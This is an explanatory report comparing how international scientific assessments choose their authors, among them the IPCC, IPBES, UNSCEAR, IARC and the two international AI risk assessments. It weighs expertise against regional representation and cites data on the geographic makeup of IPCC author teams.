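# How authors are chosen for international AI risk assessments: expertise and regional representation

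## What is an international scientific assessment, and why does it matter who writes it?

An international scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts synthesise and judge existing research for policymakers in many countries. The World Meteorological Organization published one on the ozone layer in the mid-1980s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first climate report in 1990, and IPBES, an intergovernmental platform founded in 2012, does similar work on biodiversity. Governments that disagree about what to do can use such a report as a shared account of what scientists know.

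Two assessments now cover artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union. The report is meant to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an interim edition appeared in May 2024 under an earlier title.

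The UN AI panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has forty members and a wider brief. It covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military, and reports every year. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026.

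Both assessments needed a way to choose authors. Many of the best-known researchers on advanced AI work in a handful of countries, so selecting by research reputation alone will draw heavily on those countries, and requiring geographical spread will exclude some of those researchers. The two criteria can also favour the same person.

### What an assessment does

According to the IPBES guide for authors (2018), its assessments draw on peer-reviewed papers, "grey" literature published outside journals, and indigenous and local knowledge. Authors review and combine this material, then apply expert judgement to it. Who they are matters because of this judgement. When two studies conflict, they have to decide how much weight each deserves and how confidently to state the result.

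An assessment differs from original research in that its authors run no new studies. A laboratory might test whether an AI model helps novices find flaws in software. Assessment authors compare that test with similar ones and report how far the results agree. The distinction is not absolute, since IPBES lets its authors re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question.

Assessment authors also do not recommend policy. The usual phrase is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which appears in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN AI panel. Authors may report that one safeguard fails more often than another, but governments decide whether to require either. Pouget and colleagues say this restraint protects the report's scientific standing and keeps the authors out of global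 politics.

Assessors look for wording that the evidence supports, but some assessments also involve negotiating wording that every party can accept. Scientists write the long IPCC reports, for example, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. According to Pouget and colleagues, this gives governments a stake in the findings, but it has also led to accusations that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

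Neither AI assessment has such a stage. The British government gave the chair of the International AI Safety Report full editorial control, with an advisory panel that could comment and record dissent. The United Nations' *FAQ* on its AI panel says the findings will not go through UN review or approval. Governments that cannot amend the final text have more reason to care who writes it. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for the developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the slow cycles of the IPCC and IPBES leave time for extensive review of drafts. An annual report leaves less time for review, so more depends on its authors' judgement.

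Pouget and colleagues note that important AI research often appears without peer review and that companies keep much of the best data on frontier systems private. When research hasn't been peer reviewed, assessment authors have to vet more of the evidence themselves.

### Roles, and the three steps of choosing

An assessment involves several kinds of participant, and public accounts often confuse them. An *author* drafts the text and is responsible for its findings. At IPBES, a coordinating lead author takes charge of a chapter, and lead authors write its sections and may enlist contributing authors for particular points. A *chair* oversees the whole report and may write parts of it. IPBES expects co-chairs to give 25 to 30 per cent of their time, coordinating lead authors 20 per cent and lead authors 15 per cent, all without a fee. An expert whose employer cannot spare them for a day a week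 therefore cannot take a coordinating role, whatever the selection rule.

A *reviewer* comments on drafts. In IPBES, expert reviewers register themselves, so their geographical spread depends on who hears of the call and has time to answer it. An *adviser* gives views on the work but is not responsible for the text. The interim International AI Safety Report had an advisory panel with representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN, and a separate group of senior advisers from universities, industry, civil society and government. A *government delegate* speaks for a state. In the IPBES Plenary, the assembly of member governments, delegates commission assessments, approve their summaries and accept their chapters, but do not write them.

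Readers learn little from the number of countries whose people "contributed" to a report unless they know which roles were counted, because the reviewers may come from around the world while the authors all come from a few universities.

People reach these roles in up to three steps. *Nomination* is putting a name forward, *selection* is choosing among the names, and *appointment* is formally confirming the choice. For the UN AI panel, an open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres explains in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. He recommended forty people, and the General Assembly appointed them.

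A geographical rule has different effects at each step. Suppose an assessment needs ten authors, and its founders want at least four of them to come from developing countries.

- If the rule governs nomination, at least forty of every hundred names must come from developing countries. The selectors may then rank all hundred by publications and take the top ten, among whom there may be one person from a developing country, or none. The rule has widened the pool and guaranteed nothing about the outcome.
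- If it governs selection, four seats go to developing countries whatever the ranking. With forty candidates for those four seats the selectors can be demanding. With five candidates they must take almost everyone who applied.
- If it governs appointment, governments receive a finished list, find two names from developing countries on it, and can refuse it. Either the selectors start again and the report is late, or diplomats bargain over replacements, and the choice passes to people who may never have read the candidates' work.

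A rule that guarantees each region a number of authors can still leave a weak pool of candidates if nobody has worked on nominations, and a broad call for nominations can still leave the final list as narrow as before.

### Regions, governments, passports and employers

*Regional balance* means choosing authors from different parts of the world, none of whom speaks for a government. *National representation* means giving seats to people whom governments name to speak for them. The United Nations commonly distributes seats among five regional groups of states, and the forty members of its AI panel come from all five. Because the UN has 193 member states, most countries have no citizen on the panel, which would be an obvious objection under national representation but is not one under regional balance. The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report was closer to national representation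 because its members represented countries, but they advised on the report and did not write it.

An individual likewise holds a seat either for a government or in a *personal capacity*. A delegate takes instructions from a government, which can send someone else next time, while a person serving in a personal capacity takes no instructions from a government or an employer. Being nominated by a government does not by itself make someone its delegate. Governments nominate many IPBES authors, for example, but IPBES asks them to choose independent experts.

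Serving in a personal capacity is a formal status, however, and does not show how free a member is in practice. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raise this point about the UN AI panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They accept that its members serve personally, and they say they have no evidence of capture by states or companies. They object that the report came without declarations of the members' individual interests. The General Assembly had required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, but its resolution did not require anyone to publish the disclosures, so outside readers have to take the members' independence on trust.

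Counting authors by country is also difficult because an author's *nationality* (the country of which they are a citizen) may differ from the country of their *affiliation* (the institution where they work). A Kenyan citizen who trained in Nairobi and now works at a laboratory in California counts as African by nationality and North American by affiliation. Her citizenship may go with knowledge of Kenyan languages and conditions, though a citizen who left as a child might lack it. Her workplace is a better guide to her present access to computing power and colleagues, and to whose interests might influence her. Where researchers tend to move from poorer countries to richer ones, a list can look balanced by nationality but not by workplace. The UN AI panel allows no more than two members with the same nationality and no more than two with the same affiliation.

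### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The terms usually used to judge whether an assessment succeeds come from the study of environmental science and policy. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argued that decision-makers will use information only if it has three qualities. *Credibility* means they believe the science meets their standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. *Salience* means the information bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time. *Legitimacy* means they see the process as unbiased and procedurally fair, with proper regard for the values and circumstances of those concerned. The same group published the argument in a journal the following year, as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and other fields have taken it up. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*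 used a version with "quality" and "relevance" in place of credibility and salience.

Two features of the framework matter for choosing authors. All three qualities depend on the audience, so the same report can be credible in Brussels but not in Brasília. Each quality also has a threshold, and a report that falls below one threshold is likely to fail, however well it does on the other two qualities.

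Expertise is naturally paired with credibility, and regional balance with legitimacy. Readers who cannot check the science themselves judge it by proxies, one of which, according to Cash and colleagues, is the presence of recognised experts. Legitimacy, in their account, depends on who took part, who did not, and how they were chosen. Countries left out of a process run by a few wealthy states have clear grounds for calling it unfair. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

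The pairing is too simple, for two reasons. The first is that knowledge of a place is also expertise. Cash and colleagues compared two systems for forecasting the effects of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disturbs rainfall across much of the world. In the US-affiliated Pacific islands, a centre founded in 1994 based its forecasts partly on streamflow and rainfall data from local managers, and could tell officials how rainfall would differ from one side of their island to the other. The managers believed the forecasts partly because they had supplied some of the data. Southern Africa had no such centre, and a New York research institute that tried to fill the gap struggled as a foreign organisation. The two regions differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the point but doesn't prove it. IPBES has built the same idea into its procedures and looks for holders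 of indigenous and local knowledge when it assembles author teams.

How far this applies to AI depends on the question. A researcher's home region does little to help them estimate how well a model writes computer code, but it may help them a good deal to judge how often the model fails in Hausa or Tamil, or what an automated lending system does in a country with few credit records.

The other reason is that suspicion of bias makes people doubt the science as well as the process. Cash and colleagues observe that readers tend to discount information when they think interests determined the result. They give the example of a state survey of an aquifer in the American Great Plains. State officials trust the survey because it employs the state's best geologists and its work has been peer-reviewed. Local landowners may look at the same credentials and conclude that the geologists do not understand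 conditions on their land. An AI assessment by eminent researchers from two countries could meet the same reaction in a third. The United States has already attacked the process behind the UN AI panel. The Inquirer reported that an American official complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the choice was made.

Expertise and regional representation are still not interchangeable. Cash and colleagues think that bringing developing-country scientists into an assessment dominated by the North can raise all three qualities at once, because the newcomers supply missing knowledge, ask more relevant questions and give more people a share in the result. They also warn that pushing for inclusiveness can lower credibility if outsiders come to see the science as politicized. They acknowledge that they had found no formula for the balance.

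Governments may reject an assessment they had no part in requesting, even if its authors come from many countries. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 ran to more than 1,000 pages and drew authors from over 80 countries. Cash and Clark (2001), in *From Science to Policy*, report that the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored it and that some developing countries were hostile to it. They attribute this partly to the organisers having worked apart from the convention, some of whose members rejected any outside assessment. The organisers had also focused on questions that policymakers were not asking and paid little attention to local concerns. Because the failure had several causes, the case cannot rule out that the authors' origins also made a difference.

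## How do established scientific bodies choose their authors?

The organisers of the Global Biodiversity Assessment worked separately from the governments they hoped to inform. The IPCC and IPBES let governments nominate authors, and an elected committee then chooses among the nominees. Scientists at UNSCEAR, the UN committee that assesses the effects of atomic radiation, have closer ties to governments because the committee's members are states and each state sends its own scientists. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, recruits its own experts and doesn't need governments to nominate them.

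### The IPCC

The IPCC's members are countries. Its three working groups each produce one volume of the main assessment. Each group's bureau, a small elected committee led by co-chairs, chooses the authors. The bureau follows an appendix on procedures that the IPCC first adopted in 1999 and had amended seven times by October 2013 (IPCC, 2013). Some of the amendments followed an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The IPCC accepted most of the council's recommendations in October 2010 and adopted a revised version of the whole appendix at Kampala in November 2011 (IPCC, 2011).

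Governments influence an IPCC report before its authors are chosen. A scoping meeting drafts the outline. Government focal points (the officials who deal with the IPCC), observer organisations admitted to IPCC sessions and bureau members nominate people to attend, and the bureau chooses from the nominees. The Panel, where every member government has a seat, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Because the outline sets the chapters, it determines much of the expertise the authors will need.

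The co-chairs then call for nominations. Governments, observer organisations and the bureaux identify experts for each area of the report, and the IPCC secretariat keeps the names in lists that all member governments can see. Bureau members are supposed to help the focal points in their regions, so that the lists include enough people from developing countries, developed countries and "countries with economies in transition", a UN term for mostly ex-communist states. The procedures set no minimum or maximum number of names for any country. A ministry that knows its universities well may send a long list. If another ministry sends nothing, the bureau members from its region have to find candidates themselves.

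The bureau selects authors under the general guidance and review of the working group's member governments. The IPCC also lets it go beyond the lists of nominees and choose "other experts as appropriate, known through their publications and works", so a scientist whose government overlooked or deliberately passed over them can still become an author. The bureau can use this freedom to fill a regional gap in the nominations, or to add another well-known scientist from a country that is already well represented.

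The procedures set four aims for the make-up of a group of authors:

- varied views and varied expertise, covering science, technology, society and the economy
- a geographical spread that takes in developing, developed and transition countries
- newcomers alongside people who have worked on IPCC reports before
- a balance of men and women

The first item covers views as well as expertise, so a bureau that filled a chapter with eminent researchers who all agreed with each other would not fully satisfy it. The item on previous experience also affects geography, because repeatedly reappointing experienced authors would tend to preserve the IPCC's early shortage of scientists from developing countries.

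Only the geographical criterion includes a number. Among the authors, "there should be at least one and normally two or more from developing countries." The procedures apply the four criteria to "a chapter, a report or its summary", but the number makes most sense for a chapter, since a volume with only one author from a developing country would hardly be representative. Even for a chapter, the minimum is low. Two authors make up 13 per cent of a team of fifteen, while most of the world's people live in developing countries. The rule protects against a chapter with no author from a developing country, but it isn't designed to match the distribution of population, or even of researchers.

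The definitions in the IPCC's procedures do not cover "developing country", and the rule on including authors from these countries does not specify whether an author's country is where they hold citizenship or where they work. Two authors from Brazil would satisfy the rule as fully as one from Chad and one from Nepal. Because the bureau counts coordinating lead authors and lead authors together, a chapter can comply even if none of its coordinating lead authors is from a developing country. The wording also gives the bureau discretion ("should", "normally", "aim to"), and the main check on the bureau is that it must report to the Panel on how it selected authors and how far it met the aims. The sections on selection give governments no vote on individual names, so the IPCC has no close equivalent to the UN AI panel's separate appointment step.

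The IPCC also treats knowledge of a region as expertise. Under its rules, it should make every effort to engage experts from the region a chapter covers, and it should bring in outsiders when they can make an essential contribution. A chapter on Africa could have a European specialist in tropical rainfall on its author team, but a team made up only of such specialists would need a good explanation.

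The criteria apply less firmly to other participants, and not at all to the contributing authors whom a team enlists. A team with a good regional spread can therefore draw much of its extra material from its members' existing colleagues, or it can reach people whom the lists missed. The bureaux should choose review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments on the drafts, from developed, developing and transition countries. They should also seek geographical spread among the reviewers. For the synthesis report, which draws the volumes together, the IPCC chair proposes a writing team after consulting the working group co-chairs, and the IPCC's Bureau agrees its composition. The same four criteria apply, without the minimum for developing countries.

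The procedures for choosing authors contain no test for conflicts of interest, which the IPCC handles in a separate policy.

Governments take part again at the end, when they comment on the second draft, approve the summary for policymakers line by line and accept the full chapters without discussing each line. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content, but after acceptance they may change it only to correct minor language errors or to keep it consistent with the summary.

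### IPBES

IPBES adopted its procedures in decision IPBES-3/3, and much of the text closely follows the IPCC's. The two sets of procedures differ mainly in who may propose an author and how far the selectors can depart from those proposals.

The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, an elected body that carries out IPBES's scientific and technical functions, selects the experts. IPBES (2025) tells prospective panel members that this can mean reviewing hundreds of applications. Members also guide the scoping of assessments, serve on their management committees and review drafts several times, so they have to work with the teams they have chosen.

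Once the Plenary has approved an assessment, the Expert Panel requests nominations from governments and invites names from "relevant stakeholders", IPBES's term for qualified scientific organisations, centres of excellence and institutions known for their expertise, including expertise on indigenous and local knowledge. According to the guide IPBES publishes for its authors, nominees apply through a web portal, attaching a curriculum vitae and a form declaring their interests. The portal then sends the application to the government or organisation the nominee has named, which has to approve and submit it. A government's nomination therefore does not show whether it searched the country for the best person or only approved an application it received.

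The Expert Panel then selects from the lists under a numerical limit. The rule that the Plenary adopted, in decision IPBES-3/3, is that experts chosen from the stakeholders' names "should not exceed twenty per cent". IPBES's guide presents this ceiling as a split, with 80 per cent of the selected experts nominated by governments and 20 per cent by organisations. If the Expert Panel picks a hundred people, the decision allows it to take all of them from the governments' lists, whereas the guide suggests that twenty should come from organisations.

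This ceiling applies to the people selected, however many candidates organisations nominate. Suppose organisations nominate 300 of the 500 candidates and the assessment needs 100 authors. At most 20 of those 300 can be chosen, or one in fifteen, while at least 80 of the other 200 will be, or two in five. An excellent researcher backed only by a university may therefore lose to a weaker one backed by a ministry. The effect is worst for people in countries whose governments nominate few people or prefer not to nominate their critics.

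There is still a case for the limit, because governments that nominate most of the authors will find it harder to dismiss the report as the work of outsiders, which was one of the complaints against the Global Biodiversity Assessment. A ministry also has more reason to look for good candidates if it knows they have a fair chance of being chosen.

The limit does not directly improve regional balance, because it concerns who proposed an author and not where the author comes from. A team could consist entirely of government nominees and still come mostly from Europe, if European governments sent most of the strong candidates. For geography, IPBES sets no minimum like the IPCC's and says only that the team for a chapter, report or summary should reflect "geographical representation, with appropriate representation" of developed, developing and transition countries. The team should also reflect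 a range of views and expertise, gender balance and the diversity of knowledge systems, meaning that it should include holders of indigenous and local knowledge as well as scientists. IPBES does not ask for a mixture of new and experienced authors, but it brings in newcomers through a fellowship programme for people early in their careers, who help to write chapters with a mentor's support.

When the Expert Panel selects authors for a regional assessment, it must pay particular attention to the views of its members who come from that region or have worked there. This helps because a selector in Canada, for example, may not know which institutes in Central Asia do reliable work on grassland.

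A team chosen from the lists may still be unbalanced. IPBES's *Procedures for the preparation of Platform deliverables* cites a later Plenary decision, IPBES-4/3, as the other basis of its current rules. That decision added a way to fix the imbalance. If a team lacks women, people from a region, or a needed discipline, the assessment's co-chairs and coordinating lead authors look for suitable experts. Those experts are then nominated retroactively, and the Expert Panel has to approve them. The IPCC bureau can also go beyond its lists, but at IPBES the people running the assessment do the searching. This can correct an imbalance quickly, but it also favors experts the co-chairs know.

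The IPBES conflict-of-interest policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A conflict of interest is a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for a person or organisation, while bias is a strongly held point of view. For example, a researcher who assesses pesticides while owning shares in a pesticide company has a conflict, but one who is convinced that pesticides cause most insect decline, and gains nothing from that belief, may have a bias. An author with a conflict must resolve it, for instance by selling the shares or withdrawing from the relevant discussions, or leave the work. The selectors deal with bias by choosing authors with different perspectives.

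Choosing authors from several regions can reduce bias by offsetting assumptions that researchers in one region share. It does not remove financial interests, which an author from any region may have.

Prospective authors at IPBES declare relevant interests on a form before appointment, though contributing authors normally do not fill one in. A committee examines the forms, and anyone with a conflict it cannot resolve is ineligible, but can ask the Bureau, the platform's administrative committee, for a review. The conflicts committee consists of three Bureau members, five people from member countries (one from each UN region) and a legal expert. The forms stay confidential and the secretariat destroys them five years after the person's role ends, so outside readers cannot check the committee's judgement.

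Under the same policy, anyone who helps draft a text should avoid having to approve it as a government delegate. To keep selectors and authors separate, another rule in IPBES's guide requires members of the Expert Panel or the Bureau to resign before becoming authors. At the end, the Plenary accepts the chapters and approves the summary line by line, by consensus.

### UNSCEAR

The UN General Assembly decides which states belong to the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), and each member state sends its own experts, so the countries are chosen before the individual scientists. The Assembly set up the committee in 1955 with fifteen members. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, as well as Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India and Mexico.

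By 2010 the committee had 21 members and other countries wanted to join. Canada, which chaired that year's session, wanted criteria for judging how well a state could contribute, according to the United Nations' report of the debate. The committee was due to deliver its conclusions on the subject by the end of June 2010. Its instructions, which the United Nations published with the committee's response, called for criteria "to be applied equitably to present and future members alike".

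Joining the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is slow. Under the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019), a resolution adopted in December 2018, a state that wants to join writes to the Secretary-General, who sends the Assembly a list of interested states every ten years. The next list is due in 2027. Each listed state may then designate one scientist to observe the committee's annual session. In the first year, the observers outline the expertise their states could offer. In the fourth year, the Assembly considers the committee's advice and decides whether to admit the states. A country that first expresses interest in 2028 will have to wait until 2037 to appear on a list, and some years longer for a decision.

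This procedure examines mainly the state's expertise. When the committee advises the Assembly, it must consider whether the country has taken a fair part in the work, using criteria and indicators that the Secretary-General suggested. Once a state has joined, the resolution gives nobody else a say in which scientists that state sends. A country with a strong radiation laboratory can therefore send the laboratory's best people or an official chosen for their title.

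The resolution reserves no seats for regions either. It asks the Secretary-General to report, in the fourth year after each enlargement, on how the new members have affected the committee's effectiveness, the quality of its work and "equitable geographical distribution". Further growth also depends on funding and a stronger secretariat. States still dispute these terms because they decide which countries have a seat. According to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Text on Effects of Atomic Radiation*, the Assembly committee that handled the resolution voted down proposed amendments to the membership criteria before approving the draft without a vote.

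UNSCEAR comes closest of the four bodies to national representation. A chapter in its 1966 report is titled *List of scientific experts, members of national delegations* (UNSCEAR, 1966), which reflects that members are scientists who attend for their countries. In June 2019 the committee discussed and approved two scientific reports, on the health effects of radiation and on lung cancer from radon gas. The UN Information Service (2019) counted 148 participants at the session, from 25 member states, four observer countries and eight observer organisations. These delegations approve the science themselves, and diplomats do not later review a summary line by line.

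The organisations that use the committee's reports speak well of its work, although a committee made up of states might seem likely to produce poor science. A UN General Assembly resolution cites statements by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization that nobody could develop and maintain radiation safety standards without the committee's work. This praise is weak evidence of quality, because both organisations belong to the UN system, but it does show that important users rely on the reports.

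The same resolution records a dispute about staff. UNSCEAR's secretariat prepares the documents that the delegations discuss, and the committee had to postpone its session because of a long delay in appointing the secretariat's head. The committee asked the UN's internal oversight office to examine the recruitment and make sure that the successful candidate had the scientific qualifications and credibility for the post. The delegations evidently thought their own expertise could not make up for a weak secretary. Lists of authors do not show a secretariat's influence, and rules on regional balance seldom cover it.

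### The IARC Monographs

For each volume of its Monographs, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes a Working Group in Lyon to judge how strong the evidence is that an agent, such as a chemical, a virus or an occupation, can cause cancer in people. The members write the volume together and share responsibility for all of it. In the Preamble to the series, IARC (2019) states that it selects members for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It also considers diversity in scientific approaches and views, and "demographic composition".

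The Preamble bases selection on knowledge and the absence of real or apparent conflicts of interest, and treats the other criteria as further considerations. It does not mention geography in this passage. "Demographic composition" presumably includes it, but a group drawn from only a few countries would not break any written rule. IARC (2018) used the same order when it recruited advisers to revise the Preamble, considering gender balance and demographic diversity after knowledge and conflicts of interest.

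IARC starts looking for members about a year before the meeting, when it announces the agents under review and issues a public call for experts. Anyone can suggest a name over the next four months or so, but IARC finds most of its experts by searching the scientific literature for people who have published on those agents. This reaches researchers who have no connection with a ministry or a learned society. It will also tend to favour people who work in countries that can afford large epidemiological studies and who publish in widely indexed journals, which may unintentionally reproduce existing inequalities in research.

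Before inviting experts, IARC asks them to declare their financial interests, employment, consulting, paid expert testimony in court, research support and relevant public statements. About two months before the meeting, it publishes the participants' names and affiliations with a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can report anything left out. In a list of participants for one advisory group, IARC (2024) even disclosed that a participant's spouse had a salaried job at the drug company Merck, and noted that Merck made none of the pharmaceuticals under discussion. Outsiders cannot examine such disclosures at IPBES, and Tucker and colleagues found that the UN AI panel had not published any.

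Some of the people who know most about an agent will have worked for the companies that make it. IARC can invite a few of them as Invited Specialists, who contribute to the discussion but take no part in the evaluation. They may draft only material on how people are exposed to the agent, not any description or interpretation of the cancer data. A similar arrangement might suit frontier AI, where companies hold much of the best data. Assessors could then question a company's researchers without making them responsible for the findings.

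Choosing authors for their expertise can bias an assessment, because the leading specialist on a chemical has often written the main studies of it and may be reluctant to find fault with them. IARC requires someone who had no part in a study to write or review the summary of it, and someone unconnected with the study leads the discussion at the meeting. In IARC's own view, decades of experience have confirmed the value of specialists, and the overwhelming majority of them judge the evidence objectively. Its safeguards suggest, however, that it does not rely on their objectivity alone.

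National health agencies may send representatives to the meeting, but they speak only when the chairs invite them and do not draft text or take part in the evaluations. Members of the Working Group serve as individuals. Over about eight days they try to reach consensus, which need not be unanimous, and no government approves the result. Eight days in Lyon, plus the drafts and calls beforehand, is also easier to fit around a job than the 15 or 20 per cent of working time that IPBES expects of its authors.

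IARC pays more attention to geography when it gathers evidence. For the section on exposure, the Working Group looks for data from low- and middle-income countries, where rapid development may expose people to more of a substance, and notes where information on important regions is missing. This partly addresses the worry that a group from rich countries will overlook conditions elsewhere. The approach is easier to defend when the question is whether a substance can cause cancer at all, since the answer should vary much less from place to place than exposure does. But the group can use a local survey only if someone knows it exists, and a member from the region is more likely to know.

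The table below compares the four sets of rules. "Governments" in the last column means governments acting through their delegates.

| Body | Who nominates | Who selects | Geographical rule | Conflict-of-interest rule | Do governments approve the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, observer organisations and bureau members | The working group's bureau, which may go beyond the lists | At least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries; every effort to include local experts in regional chapters | Separate policy; no test in the selection procedures | Yes, the summary line by line; they accept the chapters as a whole |
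| IPBES | Governments and expert organisations; the organisations' nominees may fill at most 20 per cent of places | The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | "Appropriate representation" of developed, developing and transition countries, with no minimum number | Confidential form before appointment; a conflict that cannot be resolved excludes the author | Yes, the summary line by line and by consensus; they accept the chapters as a whole |
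| UNSCEAR | Each member state names its own scientists | The member state; the UN General Assembly decides which states belong | No regional seats; a report on geographical distribution follows each enlargement | None in the 2018 resolution on membership | National delegations of scientists approve the reports; there is no separate line-by-line stage |
| IARC | Anyone, through a public call; IARC finds most experts by searching the literature | IARC's secretariat | None by name; "demographic composition" is a further consideration | Declaration before invitation and a published summary; people with a serious conflict cannot evaluate the evidence | No |

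## Have rules on regional balance changed who writes the reports?

The IPCC draws far more of its authors from developing countries than it did in 1990, although its rule requiring at least one or two per chapter explains little of the increase. The size of the increase depends on whether authors are counted by institution or by citizenship. In *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, published by the climate news site Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) examined the list of more than 660 authors for the seventh assessment, whose main volumes are due by 2029. She found that 42 per cent work at institutions in the Global South, a record for the IPCC's main assessments. By citizenship, half are from the South and half from the North.

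### Workplace or citizenship

Tandon defines the Global South as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia except Japan, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. By that definition, 280 authors work in the South. Half of the full list, the share with a Southern citizenship, would be about 330 authors, roughly fifty more than work in the South.

Some authors are not citizens of the country where they work. The United Kingdom has 59 authors, more than any other country, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Thirteen authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five are Saudi citizens.

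An author team can be mostly Southern by citizenship but mostly Northern by place of work. In *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*, Tandon (2025) counted 97 authors for the report, which is due in 2027. Of these, 51 are citizens of Southern countries, but only 39 work in the South.

The IPCC's own figure is closer to the count by citizenship. The IPCC (2025) announced that 51 per cent of its authors for the seventh assessment were from developing countries and countries with economies in transition. The IPCC didn't explain in the announcement how it assigned people to countries. Its categories also differ from Carbon Brief's, because Carbon Brief counts transition countries in Europe as Northern.

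The two counts differ more for Africa. A progress report by the IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026) gives Africa 15.7 per cent of the 664 authors, or about 104 people, whereas Tandon found around 70 at African institutions. If the IPCC's regional figures follow citizenship, roughly a third of its African authors work on other continents.

The number of countries on a list is a poorer guide than either measure. The IPCC counted 111 countries for the seventh assessment, but Carbon Brief counted 90. IPBES credited its 2019 global assessment to 145 experts from 50 countries, but those totals would be the same if one country had supplied 96 experts and the other 49 had supplied one each.

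### The record since 1990

Carbon Brief has counted every IPCC report's authors by workplace. The count includes coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors, but not contributing authors. The table shows Carbon Brief's results for the main assessments alongside the IPCC's own figures.

| Assessment | Share working in the Global South, from Tandon and Tandon | Share from developing and transition countries, from the IPCC and the IPCC |
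|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 10% | no figure |
| Fifth (2013–14) | no figure | 37% |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 38% | 44% |
| Seventh (due by 2029) | 42% | 51% |

The early figures are less reliable because the IPCC's secretariat kept no proper records of authors for the first three assessments. Definitions have also changed. In an earlier version of the count, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) treated Japan as part of the South and arrived at 11 per cent for 1990.

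The IPCC's figures for a single team can vary too. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported in 2010 that about 30 per cent of the fifth assessment's authors would come from developing and transition countries, but the IPCC (2018) gave 37 per cent. For the sixth assessment's volume on cutting emissions, one IPCC page gives 41 per cent and a later report gives 48. These gaps of about seven points are as large as the change from one assessment to the next, so a rise of four or five points may mean little. The rise from 10 to 42 per cent is much too large for differences in record-keeping to explain.

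A count from outside the IPCC is less favourable. *The IPCC's Lack of Geographically Diverse Expertise May Be Stymieing Climate Efforts* (Csanadi, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that 42 per cent of authors on several recent reports came from Europe and 19 per cent from North America and the Caribbean. Africa, Asia and Latin America together supplied less than a third, though more than three-quarters of the world's people live there. The commentary doesn't describe how it counted authors, so its figure for Europe is hard to compare with Carbon Brief's 38 per cent for the sixth assessment. For the seventh, the IPCC puts Europe's share at 29 per cent. Asia, where well over half of the world's people live, has 18 per cent.

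The gains have also gone mainly to the better-off countries of the South. In the sixth assessment, only 14 per cent of authors came from countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, a group that includes India and Nigeria.

The physical science volume has usually had the smallest share of Southern authors. Quartz reported that even in this volume, the share from Europe and North America fell from 68 per cent in the fifth assessment to 52 per cent in the sixth. It attributed the change to the organisers' efforts and partly to the pandemic, which moved meetings online and spared people visas and travel costs. The pandemic cannot have affected who was chosen, because the IPCC had invited the authors by April 2018, but it may have helped them take part.

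### What the rule contributed

In *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011) tested what determines how many authors a country has. They counted 4,394 author entries by country across the panel's first four assessments, published between 1990 and 2007. Experts from Europe and North America made up about three-quarters of the total, and 45 per cent of the world's countries had never had an author. All of those countries were outside "Annex I", the climate convention's list of industrialised countries and countries moving to a market economy.

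The researchers then fitted a regression model suited to uneven counts, since a few countries have very many authors and most have few or none. Income per person, population, level of higher education and whether a country is English-speaking all predicted its number of authors. Outside Annex I, participation from English-speaking countries was 2.5 times that from other countries. African countries had more authors than the model predicted from their wealth and population, while South American and Asian countries had fewer. The small island states of Oceania were the most under-represented.

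The African result is what one would expect if selectors were trying to include Africans. But the study can't confirm that they were, because it compared countries with one another, not reports written with and without the rule.

The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) gives a total of 113 authors and review editors from developing and transition countries for the seventh assessment's volume on cutting emissions. The volume has fifteen chapters, so that is seven or eight per chapter. The rule requires at least one per chapter and "normally two or more", so thirty would have been enough to comply. The IPCC applied the same minimum to the sixth assessment, so the minimum cannot explain the increase since then.

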